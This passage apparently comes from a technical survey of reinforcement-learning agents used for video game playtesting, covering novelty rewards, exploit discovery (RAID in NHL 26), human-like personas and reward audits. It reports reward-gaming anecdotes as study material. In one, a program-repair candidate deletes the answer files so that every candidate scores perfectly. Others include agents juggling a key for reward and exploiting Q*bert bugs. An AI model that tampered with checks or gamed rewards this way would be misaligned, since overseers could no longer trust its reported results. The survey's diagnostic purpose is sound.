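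*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* tested a novelty reward in a small grid level where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The agent received α/n for its nth visit to a cell in the same episode, which can make stalling worthwhile. With α at 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995, waiting one step before reaching the goal reduces the value of the goal reward by 0.005. If the agent is on its second visit to a cell, waiting there counts as a third visit and adds 0.025/3, or about 0.008.

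The table gives the average episode length after training with each discount factor. Episodes in this level ended after at most 640 steps, so an average near 635 means the agent almost never reached the goal.

| Novelty reward | α = 0.02 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | 635 |
| Kept by the agent | 61 | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | 636 | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, after subtracting the average | 52 | 51 |
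| Repaid ten steps later | 38 | 38 |

Adding a novelty reward let the agent learn a task it never learned otherwise, but it took over 60 steps where fewer than 40 were enough. In theory, subtracting all the novelty reward at the end of the episode should have fixed this, but that agent did not learn the task either. The researchers suggest that a large penalty at the end teaches the agent to treat the last part of the level, where the goal is, as bad. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a novelty reward of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode becomes a penalty of about 615 on the last.

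Subtracting the average novelty reward from each novelty reward keeps the final penalty small. The other fix was to subtract each reward ten steps after the agent received it, and to subtract any that remained at the end. This worked best overall, though other delays may suit other games. All four versions of the novelty reward in the table made the agent explore, and three of them have the same best policy as the task reward alone, but their training results were very different.

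### When a tester should keep the bonus

Later taking back the agent's exploration bonus makes sense when the test depends on reaching a particular place, such as checking whether a player can finish the castle. The bonus helps the agent find the key, and taking it back leaves no lasting incentive to stay in the tower.

If the tester wants coverage, repayment removes the incentive for it. An agent that searches the entire castle and one that takes the ten-move route both end with a novelty total of zero, so only the reward for the exit separates them, and the short route scores higher. The agent may still explore during training, before it learns that exploration earns nothing overall. Gordillo and colleagues' agents received only novelty rewards. If the program repaid those, every policy would have the same return, and standing still would be as good as exploring.

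It also matters when the counts reset. In the grid experiment they reset every episode, so an agent could earn the same rewards each time by repeating the same route. Gordillo and colleagues kept their counts throughout training, which pushed agents towards places that none of them had visited much. Keeping the counts is usually better for a tester who wants to cover a map.

Such a tester can treat novelty as the task reward and use potential-based shaping for any extra guidance. For example, the potential could be minus the walking distance to the nearest rarely visited point. This potential changes as the agents explore, so the shaping would have to follow Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. It would then help agents reach unexplored areas without giving them a reason to stop just outside them.

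## When an agent finds an exploit, has it tested the game or gamed the reward?

When a game-testing agent earns far more reward than expected, the tester has to find out why before filing a bug report, because the cause may be in the game, the reward function or the test set-up.

### Four causes of a surprising score

The table gives an example of each cause in the castle level, where the intended route takes ten moves.

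| Cause | Example | What the studio should change |
|---|---|---|
| A defect that players could use | The agent jumps onto a misplaced crate and clears the gate without the key | The level |
| A strong strategy that the designers accept | The agent jumps a gap left for skilled players and finishes in eight moves | Perhaps nothing |
| A fault in the reward or the test code | The agent picks up and drops the key for ever, because each pick-up pays 2 points | The reward |
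| An artefact that no player could reproduce | The agent passes through the closed gate, but only when the game runs at ten times normal speed | The test set-up |

Evolutionary algorithms have produced similar surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts 32 anecdotes into badly specified objectives, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that nobody had thought of, and resemblances to living things. It does not separate bugs that players could use from bugs that exist only in the laboratory. Researchers simulating a walking robot don't need that distinction, because the real world has none of the simulator's bugs, but game testers do, because players use the simulator itself.

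One of the anecdotes comes from a game, NERO, released in 2005, in which players train robots and can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots learned to wiggle straight up the walls by exploiting a bug in the game engine. The developers had to fix the bug because it defeated the purpose of the walls.

In another anecdote, a fault in the test code let one candidate's exploit affect every candidate's score. A program-repair system scored candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. Someone who examined only the other candidates would have found nothing in their behaviour to explain the scores.

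### Replaying the run

To find the cause, a tester needs to repeat what the agent did. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping the game's build version, the starting state, the sequence of actions, the expected result and the failure the agent produced. The tester can then replay the actions at normal speed in an ordinary copy of the game. If the failure disappears, it was probably an artefact, although a game with random events may need several replays.

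If the replay works, the next step is to compare the reward with what the player gained. An agent that jumps the gate gets out of the castle early, which helps a player however the reward is defined. An agent that juggles the key has collected a lot of reward but is still in the tower with the same key, so the fault is in the reward. This comparison is less useful when the reward is the game's own score, as in CoastRunners, where the circling boat did outscore human players.

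When the advantage is real and a player could obtain it, the designers have to decide whether they want it in the game, because that can't be decided from a replay.

Two checks of the same run may also disagree. Luo and colleagues point out that an animation can look successful when the player's inventory has not changed, or the game can record a change that the screen does not show. A tester who keeps both results can see this mismatch, which may itself be the defect.

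### Hide-and-seek and Q*bert

Two well-known discoveries show how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has tested the game or gamed the reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the seekers received a reward of 1 if they could see any hider and −1 if they could not, while the hiders received the opposite.

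The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area, which the researchers expected to be the last development. But after 380 million episodes, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the movement rule let agents push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

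The reward worked as intended, since the seekers saw the hiders. Whether box-riding was a defect depends on what the simulation was for. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of increasingly complex strategy, but they also list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which they hoped future work would remove. A studio would want to hear about all such unintended uses of an environment, which agents find quite often, according to OpenAI, where the team worked.

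In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train agents on the game's score. One agent learned to jump off the edge repeatedly so that an enemy would follow it and die. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues say instead that the game failed to count the lost life. If the first explanation is right, the fix would be to award fewer points, and if the second is right, it would be to correct the code that counts lives.

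Another agent finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The next level never started, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, far above the previous best of about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The agent could not do this reliably. The same agent got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs that differed only in their starting conditions. Its average score of about 263,000 did not resemble its scores in either the successful or the unsuccessful runs. A tester who insisted on seeing the bug every time would have dismissed it, but a recording of one successful run would have given the developers something to investigate.

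### A wall without collision

Bergdahl and colleagues planted two kinds of defect in small maps for a first-person shooter. They classified a wall without collision as an exploit, and five places where a player would get stuck as logical bugs.

The result is easier to interpret because the penalty for moving away from a goal equalled the reward for approaching it, so the agents could do better mainly by finding a more direct route.

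For example, suppose a goal is 10 metres away through the gap in the wall, and the way around takes the agent 5 metres further from the goal and then 15 metres back towards it. At 1 point per metre of progress towards the goal, both routes earn 10 points before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each metre walked, going through the wall is worth 9.6 points and going around it 8.4. The agent therefore has a reason to use the gap, and an oracle that compared its route with the intended one would flag the shortcut.

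In the experiment, the researchers deliberately placed a faulty wall where it offered a shortcut. A scripted bot followed its navigation mesh and never discovered that it could walk through the wall, but the fully trained agent walked through it. This kind of reward leads agents to push against any wall between them and a goal, but gives them no reason to test other walls.

The five traps lowered the agents' reward because a stuck agent makes no further progress, so a tester who investigated only high scores would have missed them all. They appeared only as clusters on the plot of where agents ran out of time. A cluster does not prove that a place is a trap, since a helicopter agent rewarded for hovering near its landing pad would produce one too. To confirm a trap, someone still has to go to the location and try to leave it.

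### Results that no player could reproduce

Training needs a great deal of play, so developers may run the game faster than normal. When Gillberg and colleagues did this with *Battlefield 2042*, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training. They warn that the physics engine, especially its collision checks, can fail at higher speeds even if the computer is fast enough to run the game. A tester who saw only the results might have mistaken this failure for holes in the game's terrain.

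They do not say exactly what went wrong, but a common problem is that objects move too far between collision checks. A character running at 5 metres per second covers about 8 centimetres between checks if the game makes 60 checks a second. If the game runs ten times faster without making more checks per second, the character covers 83 centimetres. It can then be in front of a thin gate at one check and behind it at the next, so the game never detects contact.

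Agents can learn to use this kind of failure. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft-bodied creatures whose simulator took longer time steps when a body had fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so they sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back up, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Replaying the run with shorter time steps would expose an artefact like this.

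A studio should still check some of these results. In a game whose physics depends on the frame rate, a slow computer may take the same long time steps, so the tester should also try the replay on the weakest machine the game supports.

Testers can also create artefacts by putting the game directly into the situation they want to check. Luo and colleagues note that this is useful for testing one rule in isolation, but it skips the play needed to reach that situation. If a tester starts the castle level with the gate open and the key still in the tower, any failure that follows may be impossible in normal play.

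#### Faster hands than a player's

An agent may also succeed by pressing buttons faster or more precisely than a person can. Fuchs and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained hockey agents for *NHL 26*. Their agent used the same two sticks and some of the same buttons as a player. It could act only once every five frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements by averaging each new position with earlier ones.

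The smoothing factor was 0.2. If the new position gets a weight of 0.2 at each decision and the game runs at 60 frames a second, the stick takes four decisions, or about a third of a second, to pass the centre after the agent switches from full left to full right. The agent also observes its last eight actions, which helps it tell where the smoothed stick is.

These limits restrict the agent's movements more than its perception. It receives the exact positions and velocities of the puck and the goalie, and can respond to a change within five frames, or 83 milliseconds. People usually take at least 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so some of the agent's strategies might be too difficult for players. The surest way to check is to have a tester try them with a controller.

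### Two shots in twenty runs

The goalie in *NHL 26* can have several weaknesses at once, and testers have to look for them again whenever the game changes. Fuchs and colleagues' agents started each attempt near the centre line, with only the goalie to beat. Training stopped when an agent scored in 90% of its attempts or had not improved for 50,000 steps.

The 20 runs with the ordinary reward took between 16 and 152 minutes each. Nine agents settled on a snapshot (a quick shot with little wind-up) from the left of the goal, and the other eleven on a backhand shot from the right.

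Their method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery or RAID, withholds the reward for strategies that earlier agents have already found:

1. Train an agent with the ordinary reward until it stops improving.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for using that type of shot within 2 metres of that position.
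4. Record the new agent's strategy as well, and repeat.

A strategy *z* therefore counts as new if, for every earlier strategy *z′*,

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or |position(z) − position(z′)| > 2 metres

The program does not record a strategy that scores less than 10% of the time. The agent may have learned badly, and a later agent might do better with the same shot.

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice, once for 10 rounds in 14 hours and once for 30 rounds in 48 hours. Each run found the two usual shots and eight others in its first ten rounds. New strategies then became harder to find, and 11 of the last 20 rounds in the longer run fell below the 10% threshold. That run recorded 19 strategies in total.

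The rule compares only the shots, but it also changed how agents approached the goal. Two consecutive agents skated in from opposite sides and shot from almost the same place, one with a backhand and the other with a snap shot.

The six strategies that matched human testers' exploits are stronger evidence than planted bugs would be, because the weaknesses arose during normal development and nobody told the agents about them. The testers needed sessions lasting hours to find these exploits. But Fuchs and colleagues do not say how many exploits the testers found in total, so RAID may have missed many. They also do not report any exploit that was new to the testers. They kept the six strategies secret so that players could not use them.

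### Goals that the record missed

RAID's own specification had faults. Some agents scored goals without shooting, and the original version did not record those goals, so later agents could keep earning rewards for them. The current version uses the puck's last position before the goal if there was no shot.

The same behaviour therefore exposed a gap in the test code and possibly a weakness in the goalie. Correcting the record makes later agents look for something else, but someone still has to decide whether players should be able to score that way.

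Another fault appeared when an agent shot mostly from two spots, depending on where it started. The program recorded the average of the two spots, but about a third of the agent's shots were more than 2 metres from that point, so later agents could still earn the full reward for copying those shots.

If the spots are 4.5 metres apart and the agent takes two-thirds of its shots from one of them, the average position is 1.5 metres from that spot and 3 metres from the other, so the rule excludes only the more-used spot. If the spots are 5 metres apart and the agent uses them equally, the average is 2.5 metres from each, and the rule excludes neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping nearby shots and recording each group separately. They had also seen agents use a different type of shot at each spot, but the program records only the more common type.

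With the 2-metre limit, one weakness may also appear on the list twice. If the goalie reacts too slowly to backhand shots from anywhere on the right side, two agents could exploit this from places 3 metres apart, and both strategies would be listed. The number of strategies can therefore differ from the number of weaknesses to fix.

### Checking that a fix worked

If a developer changes the goalie to stop one of these shots and runs RAID again, the fix may not have worked even if no agent uses that shot. The two RAID runs had the same goalie, yet each found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found.

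One run without an exploit proves little about whether a fix worked. Suppose, for illustration, that RAID finds a particular exploit in four runs out of five when it is present, and the developer initially gives the fix a 50% chance of having worked. One run without the exploit raises that chance to 83%, leaving about one chance in six that players can still use it. Three such runs would raise it to 99%, but at 14 hours each they would take almost two days. A partial fix could also make the shot slightly less effective, so that agents prefer other strategies while players can still score with it.

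Reusing the original agent does not solve the problem. Fuchs and colleagues explain that such agents fit the exact behaviour of the goalie they trained against, so a slight change in its behaviour may make them miss even if the weakness remains. The researchers recommend that a tester imitate the old strategy by hand.

A studio could also train a new agent and reward it only for the old type of shot from the old position. If the agent learned to score often, the exploit would still be there. If it failed, the tester would at least know that the agent had been trying the right shot from the right position.

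A recorded failure may also stop being a failure because the requirements have changed, as Luo and colleagues point out. If the designers decide that a certain shot should beat the goalie, a replay of that shot scoring is no longer evidence of a bug.

### A strategy that the reward concealed

An agent's reward may also steer it away from a strong strategy. *Balancing Player Experience without Players* (Ojala, 2025) gives an example from Supercell's *mo.co*, in which groups of players fight monsters. One item, the Squid Blades, makes a player invisible after a short time without attacking. The best plan is for all four players to sneak past the monsters straight to the boss.

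The agents instead attacked the monsters on the way, which made the agents visible again. They got the largest reward for completing the dungeon, but they also got smaller rewards for hitting and killing monsters. A designer who relied on the agents' results could think the Squid Blades were weak and make them stronger, even though players had already found a very effective way to use them.

In the final stage of training, Supercell tried rewarding only survival, damage to the boss and killing the boss. The agents sometimes learned to sneak past, but often could not find the boss. Neither set of results would be a safe basis for changing the item.

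### Who decides what counts as an exploit?

The hockey agent's reward does not distinguish exploits from good shots, and Fuchs and colleagues note that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. The goals scored without shots are an example of an exploit that would have been hard to define in advance. A high success rate is a reason to examine a strategy, but not proof of an exploit, because designers may want a difficult move to work nearly every time.

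Software can help sort the recordings, but it also needs information about what is normal in a particular game. In *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a flying boat may be a physics failure in one game and valid in another. They asked AI models to find, describe and time the glitches in 5,238 clips from 120 games. The best model working alone scored 26% on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses glitches or reports false ones. A system that gathered context about the game and generated arguments for and against each suspected glitch raised the average score of six openly available models from 14% to 36%.

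The researchers tested models that are now well out of date, so current ones may do much better. The clips also came from a forum where players post glitches, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would raise false alarms during hours of normal play. A strategy can also be an exploit without looking wrong on screen. For example, a recording of a backhand goal does not show whether the designers meant that shot to be so reliable.

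People can then use that decision to direct the next search. RAID can start with a list of shots the designers want to keep and exploits the studio knows about but could not fix. The agents earn nothing for those, so they have to look for other ways to score.

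## Can a reward make an agent play like the people who will buy the game?

How hard a fight is depends on the player, unlike a bug such as a hole in the floor, which is there for everyone. If a designer wants to know how often customers will lose that fight, the agent has to fight roughly as they would.

### Agents that are rewarded only for winning

*Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) compares results from 25 human players with those of an agent rewarded only for the outcome of the game. The game, built at Ubisoft, is a turn-based shooter in which three heroes have ten turns to destroy an enemy team. The heroes can all shoot and stab. One can also heal allies, another can strengthen their attacks, and the third can shield them.

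The players strengthened an attack about once every two turns, and the agent almost never did. On two new levels, the players' win rate rose from 88% to 95%, while the agent's stayed at 33%. A designer who relied on the agent would have missed that the new levels were easier, and might have removed the option to strengthen attacks, which players used often.

The agent was also bad at winning, and more than half its games ended in draws. In an earlier version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning won 89% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of poor training. A much stronger agent could mislead in the opposite direction, by making the level look easier than it is for people who make mistakes.

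Some balance questions don't need human-like play. In *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (2018), de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues rebuilt the basic mechanics of *The Sims Mobile* as a separate program and simulated thousands of games. They found actions that were unbalanced and rewards that made no difference, and the results influenced the game's design.

### Two platform games

An agent's score can also track a game's difficulty when the agent plays nothing like a person. In *Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents*, Politowski, Petrillo and colleagues (2023) made several versions of two simple games and compared trained agents, a random agent and two people, one of them an experienced player. In Batkill, one of the games, the player fights off bats and scores the number killed minus the number of hits taken. The table gives median scores for the experienced player,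 the random agent and the agents with the longer training. PPO and A2C are two training algorithms.

| Batkill version | Experienced player | PPO agent | A2C agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two slow bats | 78 | 18 | 29 | −13 |
| 2: three bats | 21 | −7 | −44 | −27 |
| 3: faster bats | −67 | −53 | −112 | −73 |
| 4: longer wait between attacks | −74 | −96 | −121 | −98 |
| 5: jumping allowed | −36 | −40 | −56 | −56 |

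(The published settings for versions 2 and 3 are identical, but the text says that the bats are faster in version 3.)

The PPO agent's score fell and rose with the player's. In the other game, Jungle Climb, the researchers expected a second gap in each platform to make climbing easier. The experienced player and the longer-trained PPO agent both scored slightly lower, so the designers could have learned from the agent's score that their change hadn't worked.

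The researchers also used the random agent to test whether each version depended on luck. They reasoned that skill matters little if the random agent does as well as the others, and concluded that versions 3 and 4 depend mostly on luck. But on version 2, the A2C agent scored below the random agent, while the experienced player beat the random agent by 48 points. A studio that had trained only with A2C would have blamed luck for the low score, when the agent was badly trained.

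Shortening the training also didn't produce a convincing beginner. The PPO agent given a tenth of the training outscored the fully trained one on three of the five versions. All these comparisons are rough because each score is the median of only two three-minute sessions.

Politowski and colleagues gave their agent 5 for a kill and −5 for being hit, plus small terms meant to make it behave more like a person, including −0.1 for each attack and −0.2 for each jump. The agent still attacked and jumped constantly. The sizes of the rewards may explain why. An attack raises the expected reward if it kills a bat more than once in 50 tries, and a jump does so if it avoids a hit more than once in 25.

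### Personas with different goals

A designer can build several agents with different goals instead of correcting one agent's habits. *Generative Agents for Player Decision Modeling in Games* treats a player as someone who pursues whatever they find desirable, and a program can represent those preferences as a utility function. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build *procedural personas*, which have different goals and each represent a type of player. The personas need no trained policy because they choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game.

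In the castle level, one persona might be rewarded for a quick exit and another for each room it visits. A designer could then see how a hurried player and a curious player would each approach the level. But on a level with only one route, both personas would do much the same thing.

People also change their minds as they play. In *Playtesting* (2021), Ariyurek and colleagues proposed a *developing persona*, whose goals change during the game. A player might collect treasure until their health runs low, then head for the exit. The researchers also rewarded agents for reaching situations unlike those in earlier runs, because a human tester remembers which paths they have already tried. They tested these ideas in simple two-dimensional games and in the shooter *Doom*.

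### When the style outweighs the game

Training a separate agent for every persona takes a long time. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, trained a single agent, called CARI, to follow many different rewards. The reward at each step is

r = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where each e measures something that happened, such as a stabbing, a successful shot or a win, and each w is its weight. The program picks new weights at random for every game and includes them in the agent's observations. After 15 hours of training, a designer can request any mix of weights. Training seven separate agents took 105 hours.

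A larger weight does not always produce more of the intended style. Suppose the agent gets w for each turn its heroes stay spread out and 5 for winning, and it could win on turn 4 of 10. Ignoring discounting, winning on turn 4 returns 4w + 5, and stalling until the game ends in a draw returns 10w. With w at 0.5, winning gives 7 and stalling gives 5. With w at 1, winning gives 9 and stalling gives 10. The designer wanted a player who spreads out more, and got one who avoids winning. (The best plan at either weight is to stall and then win on the last turn, but that is hard to time.)

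The researchers think this happened to two of their separately trained agents, which they rewarded for keeping the heroes close together or far apart.

| Style | Separate agent: won | Separate agent: drew | CARI: won | CARI: drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win only | 89% | 3% | 92% | 2% |
| Close together | 44% | 38% | 72% | 14% |
| Far apart | 26% | 48% | 41% | 39% |

The explanation fits the spread-out agent better than the stay-together agent. The published weight for staying close together is negative and penalizes heroes more the farther apart they are, so extra turns should have reduced the stay-together agent's reward unless the researchers' rescaling changed this. CARI won more often with both styles but followed them less closely. In the stay-together style, its heroes were 4.8 cells apart on average, compared with 3.0 for the separate agent.

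Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, used the same approach at Sony on a much larger game, *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which the player hunts animal-like machines. Their reward keeps the task part fixed and adds 18 weighted styles. One style rewarded the agent for removing parts from a machine. With this style, the agent removed more than twice as many parts as with other styles, but did so crudely, with explosive ammunition. This happened because the reward counted destroyed parts as well as detached ones, and changing the style's weight would not make the reward favour careful shooting.

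The weights also make difficulty harder to measure. As the researchers raised the weight for close combat, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. A designer who wants to know how hard the game is for people who like close combat could report any win rate in that range, depending on the weight.

### Matching players' statistics

Human data can help with this choice. *UBCL* (2025) notes that CARI has no explicit mapping between its weights and the way people play, so it is difficult to reproduce a particular human style. CARI's designers addressed this in their next agent, CARMI, which receives a target for each of five statistics, such as shots or stabs per turn. The reward at step t is

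r = d(t−1) − d(t)

where d is the distance between the agent's statistics and the targets. The last step also subtracts the remaining distance. As with the helicopter's progress reward, the agent can't profit by moving away and back again.

The targets are relative to other players on the same level. A target of −1.96 for shooting means shooting as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least. The designer can therefore give the agent the same target on a level that nobody has played and see what it does.

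The researchers sorted their players into three groups by style and gave the agent targets from each group. The table shows how often each group and the agent imitating it won.

| Group | Players, training levels | Players, new levels | CARMI, training levels | CARMI, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 52% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% | 67% | 52% |
| All | 88% | 95% | 68% | 74% |

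CARMI correctly predicted that the new levels would be easier overall but harder for the third group. A designer would want to know this, but the players' figure for that group has a margin of error of 25 percentage points either way, so the drop may be due to chance.

CARMI won about 20 percentage points less often than the players. Its reward includes nothing for winning, so a pointless shot counts as much as a useful one if the totals match. On the new levels, CARMI's overall mix of statistics was hardly closer to the players' than the win-only agent's was. The difference from the players was 0.78 for CARMI and 0.80 for the win-only agent on one measure, and CARMI was slightly further away on another.

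Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues warn that longer games offer more ways to reach the same totals. In a strategy game, an agent might gather the right amount of resources in a way no player would, giving the designers misleading feedback. The researchers suggest adding more statistics, which leaves the agent less freedom.

### Learning a style from comparisons

Some play styles are easier to recognise than to measure. In Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an agent had to get around two walls to reach a goal. Rewarded for getting there quickly, it dragged itself along the walls, which looks wrong for a human character. The team added a penalty for being near a wall. When the penalty was too large, the agent strayed too far from the walls, and when the reward and penalty were badly balanced, it went to the spot furthest from the walls and never reached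 the goal.

The team then let designers teach the style by choosing between recordings:

1. An agent that can already do the task produces some runs.
2. The designer sees two short clips and picks the one closer to the desired style.
3. A neural network learns from these choices to predict how well a situation fits the style.
4. The agent trains on this predicted style reward plus the task reward, and produces new runs to compare.

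Fifty comparisons were enough, but the team judged the style by the average distance from the nearest wall, which a program could have measured from the start. The result is weaker evidence about styles such as "stealthy", which have no such measurement to check against.

The learned reward still needed a weight, and at first the agent followed the style but failed the task. Potential-based shaping improved both. But this shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so if the fastest path runs along the wall, it is still the best one. The agent would then keep the style only while its training was incomplete. The team's description omits the discount factor, and if the code did too, a small part of the style reward would remain (about 1% per step at a factor of 0.99). A designer who wants a lasting change of style needs a reward that changes which policy is best.

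*Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021), the workshop paper on this work, also proposes adjusting the weight automatically. The designer sets a minimum task reward. For example, if the agent loses 1 point per second, a minimum of −15 gives it 15 seconds. The program raises the style weight while the agent has time to spare and lowers it as the agent approaches the limit. When the team set the minimum at the agent's starting performance, the agent had no time to spare and stayed close to the walls.

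### Setting a frequency instead of a weight

Designers can specify the style itself in similar terms. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried ordinary penalties:

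r = task reward − w₁(not looking) − w₂(in lava) − w₃(no energy)

Each bracket is 1 when the agent does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried seven values for each weight. With the first two penalties, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met the requirements and did the task well. With all three penalties, none of the 343 combinations did.

In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on how often a behavior may occur, and the program adjusts the penalty for that behavior to meet the limit. If the agent spends 5% of its time in lava and the limit is 1%, the program raises the penalty for lava. Once the agent is under the limit, the program lowers the penalty again, so the task reward has more influence on what the agent learns.

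This worked for each of five constraints separately. With all five at once, the agent met every constraint but never learned to reach the goal, because doing very little was the easiest way to comply. The researchers then added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to succeed in 99% of episodes, and it learned to meet all six.

Roy and colleagues were designing computer-controlled characters, but a tester could take the frequencies from playtests. However, a frequency doesn't specify timing, so an agent that looks at the marker 90% of the time might look away at the one moment when every player would be watching it. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues also point out that this method doesn't produce the variety of styles they need for playtesting.

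### Copying people directly

Designers can avoid writing a style reward by showing the agent what to do. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a designer plays a level, watches the agent copy them, and takes back the controls to correct it. In one test, the agent had to ride an elevator, press a button to create a bridge and shoot down a wall. The copying agent succeeded 90% of the time after about four minutes of training. An agent with a carefully tuned reward reached 92% but needed more than 13 hours, and one rewarded only for getting closer to the goal never succeeded.

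An agent that copies a demonstration doesn't always follow it more closely than one trained with a reward. In a large city level, the agent with the tuned reward stayed much closer to the demonstrated path than the copying agent did. In the elevator test, reinforcement learning found a route the designer didn't want. The researchers note that finding such routes would be very useful to someone looking for exploits.

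They also surveyed 16 professional designers about what a testing agent should do. On a scale from 1 to 7, the designers gave 6.8 to exploring beyond the demonstrations, 5.9 to having different personas and 4.6 to copying the demonstrations exactly. CCPT, which mixes imitation with a novelty reward, is one attempt to provide some of that exploration. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) addresses personas by training one model to imitate several styles, with an extra input to select between them.

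It also matters whom the agent copies. Unlike most customers, professional testers try to break the game. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Arıyürek, 2022) describes human-like testing agents and synthetic ones that get their goals from the game's scenarios. In the original 2019 study, Ariyurek and colleagues collected 427 recordings of human testers and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the testers' goals. On levels containing 45 bugs, both kinds of agent were competitive with the human testers. That is good evidence for copying testers to find bugs, but an agent that copies testers would be a poor guide to how difficult a customer will find the game.

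### Authentic behaviour in 2026

In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts write that authentic behaviour is still much harder to train than superhuman play. They say that turning qualitative design goals into a mathematical reward is often difficult and unintuitive. They add that the alternatives have problems too, because copying players usually takes many recordings, which a studio rarely has while the game is still changing, and inverse reinforcement learning is often unstable. They also say that nobody has established whether designers should guide training with demonstrations, comparisons or reward terms.

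The researchers' examples are characters that customers play against, which have different requirements from testing agents. Playtesters found the company's trained football goalkeeper more believable than the old scripted one. The agent trained to control soldiers in *Battlefield 6* gained reward for getting closer to a waypoint and lost it for hitting obstacles. The researchers judged its movement smoother and more human than that of the scripted soldiers, although the reward had no term for either quality. They attributed the scripted soldiers' stiffness mainly to the navigation mesh, which the trained agent did not have to follow.

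## How can a faulty reward be found and repaired before its test results are trusted?

A designer can find some reward faults with arithmetic before training, but others appear only in the training records or on video. A reasonable audit therefore has four steps: compare the returns of imagined playthroughs, log each reward term separately, score the agent on planted bugs that it gets no reward for finding, and watch the episodes with the highest returns.

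### Comparing imagined playthroughs

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes eight checks for reward functions. In one, the designer picks two playthroughs where everyone would agree which is better, adds up the rewards in each, and checks that the better one has the higher total. Seven of the nine driving reward functions described earlier failed this check because they gave a higher total to crashing than to staying parked.

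In the castle level, the agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose a tester wants to know whether players can leave without the key, and the designer adds a bonus for the first time the agent picks up the key. The table lists five playthroughs, from most to least useful to the tester.

| Playthrough | Return with a bonus of 3 | Return with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
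| Jumps the gate from a misplaced crate, leaves on move 6 without the key | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Takes the key on move 4, leaves on move 10 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Takes the key on move 4, leaves on move 20 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Takes the key on move 4, never leaves | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 3, the intended route earns slightly more than the crate route, so a fully trained agent would fetch the key and the tester would never learn about the crate. A bonus of 1 ranks the five playthroughs correctly, but it would still hide a nine-move keyless route, which returns only 4.3. A potential-based term for holding the key would avoid the problem because it leaves no lasting bonus.

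The designer can check the reward by inventing a defect of the kind the test should find and making sure that exploiting it earns more than playing normally. This doesn't require knowing about a real defect in the game.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns comparisons like these into a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. In the version that Ma and colleagues used for their racing agents, the score is the share of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. The five playthroughs form ten pairs, and the bonus of 3 gets nine of them right, for a score of 0.8. The one pair it gets wrong includes the best playthrough, and that mistake would ruin the test despite the high score. The score is also unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

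According to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a reward learned from data can have a low error on that data and still produce a very poor policy, mainly because training takes the agent into situations the data did not cover.

#### How much risk the reward accepts

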